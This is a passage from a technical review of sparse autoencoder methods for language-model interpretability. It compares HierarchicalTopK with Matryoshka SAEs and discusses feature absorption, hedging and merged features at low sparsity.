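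The almost-dead latents can explain very little of the lost accuracy. Their plotted counts reach only about 500 out of 65,536 latents, or 0.8% of the dictionary. At $k=128$, an average latent is active on one token in 512, so even if all 500 had been that active before the change, they would have filled only about one of the 128 places on each token. Lowering $k$ to 32 removes 96 latents per token, and nearly all of them are still regularly active on other tokens. A more likely cause is that plain TopK never trains the strongest 32 latents to reconstruct the activation without the other 96. The almost-dead latents would then be a side effect of the lower cutoff.

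The second measurement is more directly relevant to that explanation. Balagansky and colleagues ranked the active latents on each token by strength and computed the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and that of the next latent in the ranking, $e_{(i)}\cdot e_{(i+1)}$ for directions of length 1. Similarity increased toward the weaker latents in the TopK SAE but decreased in the HierarchicalTopK SAE. They consider the decreasing pattern ideal.

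The paper does not explain why this is ideal, but a plausible reason is that less overlap among the weaker latents lets a user stop at any point with less harm to the reconstruction. When two neighbouring latents have similar directions, both help reconstruct the same part of the activation, and dropping one leaves that part only partly reconstructed. With less overlap, each latent adds something more separate. The measurement covers only neighbours in the ranking, though, so the 50th direction could still overlap with the first. Overlap is also not always a fault, because related concepts may really have similar directions in the language model.

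### What the experiments leave untested

All the accuracy figures measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations. None of them measure whether the language model still works when it runs on the reconstruction. SAEBench includes such a test, called loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the language model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. A score of 1 means the replacement leaves the loss unchanged. This test would have been especially useful here, because Gao and colleagues had found that the two kinds of error diverge when $k$ changes after training. A small difference in explained variance could therefore matter more or less than its size suggests.

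Balagansky and colleagues also did not use SAEBench's test for feature absorption, in which a specific latent stops a more general one from activating. Karvonen and colleagues found that reconstruction accuracy did not reliably predict results on their other tests. Running the whole suite took them about 65 minutes per SAE on a consumer graphics card, plus a one-time setup, for SAEs a quarter of this size. Some of the tests would have been more informative than others. Chanin found that scores on two of them, which measure the effect of removing selected latents, can get worse as an SAE trains for longer. The most reliable test, added later, measures how well a few latents can classify text across 113 datasets.

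Another open question is whether the latents respond consistently to meaning. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether latents that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. For rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, the probability of staying active fell from 0.645 at $k=32$ to 0.497 at $k=128$, even as reconstruction improved. Many of these latents were just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording was enough to make them inactive.

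A HierarchicalTopK SAE might behave differently, because raising $k$ only adds latents to those already active. If a latent is among the strongest 32 on the original text, raising $k$ to 128 cannot make it less likely to appear on the paraphrase. Any fall in the average would have to come from the weaker latents that were added. A user could then treat the strongest latents as more dependable, but measuring the difference would require running the paraphrase test on such an SAE.

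Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their work. First, they write that they tested only Gemma-2 2B and one collection of web text. That sentence probably dates from the preprint, which had no Qwen experiment, but even with Qwen the evidence in the paper covers only one layer in each of two models. Second, they used automated scores in place of human judgement, and they call for user studies to check whether the two agree. Such a study could also compare people's explanations of a token at 10, 50 and 128 latents, which the detection score cannot do because it is computed for each latent separately.

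## How the method differs from Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

Balagansky and colleagues mention Matryoshka SAEs when discussing related work but report no experiments comparing HierarchicalTopK with them. Two different designs share the name, and both adapt a 2022 technique that trains the first entries of an embedding vector to work on their own as a smaller embedding.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) nest dictionaries by training fixed first portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) nest sparsity levels by training the strongest few latents on each input to reconstruct it. HierarchicalTopK also nests sparsity levels, but the preprint by Balagansky and colleagues cites only the first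 of these two papers.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues wanted to fix feature absorption, a problem that gets worse as dictionaries grow. In a small language model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily" because a separate latent had taken over that word. Absorption lets the SAE use one fewer active latent, since the direction for "Lily" can include the female part, but anyone using the general latent to find female words will miss some of them.

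To prevent this, the nested-dictionary objective numbers the latents from 1 to $D$ and picks a set $M$ of portion sizes, the largest of which is $D$. The loss adds up the errors of all the portions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dict}} = \sum_{m\in M}\Big\|x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} l_i e_i\Big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents, and $\alpha$ is its weight. BatchTopK chooses the active latents once, from the whole dictionary, and each portion uses only the active latents it contains. If the "Lily" latent lies outside the first portion, that portion has to reconstruct "Lily" without it, so training favors keeping the general latent active.

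Bussmann and colleagues tested a Matryoshka SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, with 65,536 latents and portions of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. To measure absorption, they trained classifiers to recognise a token's first letter from the model's activations, found the matching latents, and counted how often a more specific latent replaced them. With 40 active latents on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It also used one latent per letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE.

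Reconstruction was slightly less accurate, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%. At higher $L_0$, the language model's predictions were about as good with either reconstruction. Training took about 50% longer.

Evidence on the interpretability of Matryoshka SAEs is mixed. Bussmann and colleagues found that their automated scores were similar to those of BatchTopK SAEs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard found that nested dictionaries trained on layer 2 of the same model scored below plain TopK SAEs. The latents in the smallest portion were easier to explain than those in the full dictionary.

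Bussmann and colleagues used the same layer and dictionary size as the HierarchicalTopK experiments, but different text and half as many tokens. Their BatchTopK baseline explained 72% of the variance at 40 latents, while the TopK SAE trained by Balagansky and colleagues explained about 86% at 64. The results are therefore not directly comparable, and only a new experiment could show which method does better.

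The two methods also replace different sets of models. A Matryoshka SAE can replace several SAEs of different dictionary sizes, but Bussmann and colleagues still trained five Matryoshka SAEs, one each for 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 active latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that this kind of training does not guarantee that the same useful features appear at different sparsity levels. A HierarchicalTopK SAE has one dictionary size and keeps the same latents at every $k$.

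### Fixed and changing order

A latent's place in a nested dictionary is the same for every token, while in HierarchicalTopK it depends on how strongly the latent is active. Suppose a dictionary has four latents, with these activations on two tokens:

| Token | 1: female | 2: place | 3: "Lily" | 4: sentence start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lily" | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| "She" | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the first portion of a nested dictionary contains latents 1 and 2, that portion has to reconstruct both tokens from the female latent alone. HierarchicalTopK instead starts with the "Lily" latent on the first token and the female latent on the second. Renumbering the latents would change the nested-dictionary loss but not the HierarchicalTopK loss.

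This difference affects absorption. Let $f$ be the female direction and $g$ the direction for what is specific to "Lily", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation is $f$ on "She" and $f+g$ on "Lily", ignoring sentence position. A two-latent SAE could learn $f$ and $g$ and use both on "Lily". Or it could learn $f$ and the merged direction $(f+g)/\sqrt{2}$, and use only the merged one on "Lily", which is absorption. Both dictionaries reconstruct "She" perfectly. Their losses on "Lily" are:

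| Loss | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k=2$ | 0 | 0 |
| HierarchicalTopK, $K=2$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nested dictionary, $f$ alone in the first portion | 1 | 2 |

The nested-dictionary loss is lower with separate latents, but the hierarchical loss is lower with absorption. In the earlier example of the activation $(1,1)$, merging two concepts increased the error on tokens where the second occurred without the first. Here the second never occurs without the first, so merging them does not increase the error.

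Real SAEs may behave less neatly. When a token has dozens of concepts and $k$ is limited, plain TopK also benefits from absorption, because it frees a place for another latent. HierarchicalTopK may therefore have only slightly more absorption than plain TopK, or no more. But the similarity in name is no reason to expect it to reduce absorption as nested dictionaries do.

### Nested sparsity levels

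Zaigrajew and colleagues developed their method for CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. With $\mathcal{L}(k)$ again standing for the squared error with the $k$ strongest latents, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i\,\mathcal{L}(k_i), \qquad k_1 < k_2 < \dots < k_h.$$

HierarchicalTopK is the special case with levels $1,\dots,K$ and equal weights that add up to 1. Multi-TopK, the earliest of these losses for language-model SAEs, has the same form:

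| Loss | Sparsity levels | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-TopK | $k$ and $4k$ | 1 and 1/8 |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | doubling from 64, then all 6,144 latents | equal, or larger for small $k$ |
| HierarchicalTopK | 1 to 128, or a subset | equal |

Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the levels as powers of two, but their main models start at $k=64$. They tried uniform weighting, which sets every $\alpha_i$ to 1, and reverse weighting, which sets $\alpha_i=h-i+1$ so that the smallest $k$ gets the largest weight.

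After training, they usually dropped the TopK step and let every latent with a positive value stay active. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, reverse weighting then left 17% of the latents active with an FVU of 0.007, while uniform weighting left 25% active with an FVU of 0.002. With a dictionary of 6,144 latents, each 768-number embedding therefore had roughly 1,050 or 1,550 active latents, far more than a person could read.

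Their progressive-recovery test is closer to how people would use HierarchicalTopK. They rebuilt each embedding from its strongest latents, gradually adding more. TopK SAEs trained at $k=32$ and $k=64$ stopped improving soon after the number of latents passed the $k$ they were trained at, whereas the nested-sparsity SAEs kept improving. The nested-sparsity SAEs soon overtook the TopK SAE trained at $k=32$, though they did slightly worse with very few latents. This is unsurprising, since their loss had no term for $k$ below 64.

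In February 2025, three months before HierarchicalTopK, Zaigrajew and colleagues published an SAE objective that trains one dictionary at several sparsity levels. Nabeshima and Bussmann had each described nested dictionaries in online posts in December 2024. Zaigrajew and colleagues call those posts independent proposals of the same method, although the losses differ. Peter and Søgaard also say they arrived at nested dictionaries independently.

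HierarchicalTopK's main additions are practical. It covers 1 to 128 latents, the range people use when interpreting SAEs, and Balagansky and colleagues tested it on language models against SAEs trained for individual levels. Including every level in training seems less important, since including every 8th level worked equally well. But widely spaced levels worked less well, so a list that starts at 64 and doubles would probably work poorly for a user who wants 10 or 30 latents.

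Zaigrajew and colleagues' code runs the decoder separately for each level, which they list as a limitation and suggest fixing with custom GPU code. The fast kernels solve this problem.

### A comparison of the two designs on images

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared both designs with plain TopK on image data. They tested whether an SAE's latents form a hierarchy from general to specific concepts, such as birds, then chickens, then roosters. They linked a general latent to a specific one if the general latent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the specific one was, giving more weight to cases with stronger activations. They then removed small isolated groups, latents with too many links, and redundant links.

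The table gives averages over three training runs with 6,144 latents each. DINOv2 is an image model trained without text. Gemma-4 is a Google model, and its figures come from its internal activations as it processes images.

| Measurement | TopK | Nested dictionary | Nested sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth, CLIP | 3.67 | 3.00 | 5.67 |
| Latents at depth 3 or more, CLIP | 80 | 2 | 1,147 |
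| Maximum depth, DINOv2 | 4.67 | 2.00 | 6.33 |
| FVU at $k=64$, CLIP | 0.110 | 0.107 | 0.112 |
| FVU at $k=64$, DINOv2 | 0.203 | 0.222 | 0.232 |
| FVU at $k=64$, Gemma-4 | 0.192 | 0.215 | 0.205 |

Nested sparsity produced deeper hierarchies, and its general latents were more often active together with one of their specific latents. But depth is only a rough sign of quality. On CLIP, latents became clearly more specific from the first level to the second, but their specificity hardly changed after that. Some links also reflected quirks of CLIP itself. For example, one latent for "pool" covered both swimming pools and billiard tables, probably because CLIP learns from captions.

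Neither design removed absorption entirely. Grandien and colleagues describe a soft form, in which the general latent stays active but weakens as the specific one strengthens, so a count of active latents would miss it. The 90% rule also excludes most pairs with ordinary absorption from the hierarchy, so the scores for linked pairs understate how common it is.

The result applies to HierarchicalTopK only by a weak analogy. Grandien and colleagues trained the nested-sparsity SAE at sparsity levels from 64 to 6,144 and tested it at 64, so all the extra levels were above the tested one. At those levels, there is room for a general latent and a specific one to be active together. HierarchicalTopK instead adds levels below the maximum, where fewer latents can be active and using one latent for both leaves room for another. It could therefore produce shallower hierarchies than the version they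 tested.

### Do very small values of k reward merged features?

Absorption requires a dictionary with room for both concepts. If there is room for only one and the two are correlated, the latent for one picks up part of the other, because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one well (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*). In a toy SAE with a single latent, the second concept occurred only with the first, in 20% of cases. The latent was still about a quarter as similar to the second concept as to the first.

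Nested dictionaries are prone to hedging because their first portions are small. Chanin and colleagues therefore conclude that nested dictionaries reduce absorption but increase hedging. Giving the smaller portions less weight helped. On Gemma-2 2B, several test scores were best when each portion had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one.

Any latent in HierarchicalTopK can be the strongest on a token, so the method avoids small dictionaries. In the same study, hedging increased sharply in narrow SAEs, while a very low $L_0$ had only a minor effect on it. This suggests that HierarchicalTopK should show less hedging than a nested dictionary.

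Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) later found more reason for concern in *Sparse but Wrong*. They trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known concepts, with enough latents for all of them. The SAEs still mixed correlated concepts when $L_0$ was below the true average number of active concepts. With five concepts, two of them active on average, an $L_0$ of 1.8 caused mixing even when training started from the correct dictionary.

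The mixed latents also gave better reconstructions. In a larger example with 50 concepts, 11 of them active on average, an SAE trained at $L_0=5$ had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same sparsity. Better reconstruction with very few latents can therefore be a sign of merged concepts. This matters for HierarchicalTopK because its clearest advantage over plain TopK was with one or two latents.

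Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right $L_0$ for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B is around 200. At that level, decoder directions overlapped least on average, and classification from a few latents worked about as well as at any other level. They warn that the overlap measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the exact optimum. If the estimate is roughly right, $L_0$ is too low at every level of a HierarchicalTopK SAE with $K=128$, and also in the TopK and BatchTopK baselines at 32, 64 and 128. The question is then whether the hierarchical loss makes the mixing worse than in those baselines.

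Neither study includes a nested-sparsity loss in its main experiments. The closest test changed $L_0$ during training. SAEs that started with $L_0$ too high and lowered it to the correct value learned the right concepts, but those that started with it too low never fully recovered. HierarchicalTopK trains high and low levels at the same time, so this result is not enough to determine whether it learns the right concepts.

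The hierarchical loss probably puts only limited pressure on latents to merge concepts, because few of its terms come from very small levels. With $K=128$, levels 1 to 8 are one sixteenth of the terms, though their share of the loss is larger because their errors are larger. If the loss used only levels 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, with equal weights, half of its terms would come from levels 1 to 8. Most of the levels above 8 have room for separate latents, and a merged direction can raise the error on tokens where the concepts occur apart. A user who is still concerned about merging could leave the smallest levels out of $J$.

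This reply works for concepts that sometimes occur separately, but not for the "Lily" example, where the specific concept never occurs without the general one and merging carries no penalty at any level. The greater stability that Gerasimov and colleagues found is not evidence against merging, because different training runs can learn the same merged direction. A first check would be to compare the average overlap of all decoder directions in a HierarchicalTopK SAE and a TopK SAE trained at 128, which requires only their weights.

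### Letting the input determine k

Other methods choose $k$ automatically for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the activation's entries, to estimate how complex the text is. An S-shaped function converts this score into a value of $k$, and the SAE keeps that many latents, so more complex text gets more of them. This takes one training run instead of one per sparsity level. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns the number of latents for each input together with the rest of the SAE, which takes more compute. With HierarchicalTopK, the user chooses $k$. A probe like the one in AdaptiveK could choose $k$ for a trained HierarchicalTopK SAE, but the probe's complexity score might not match the amount of detail a researcher wants.
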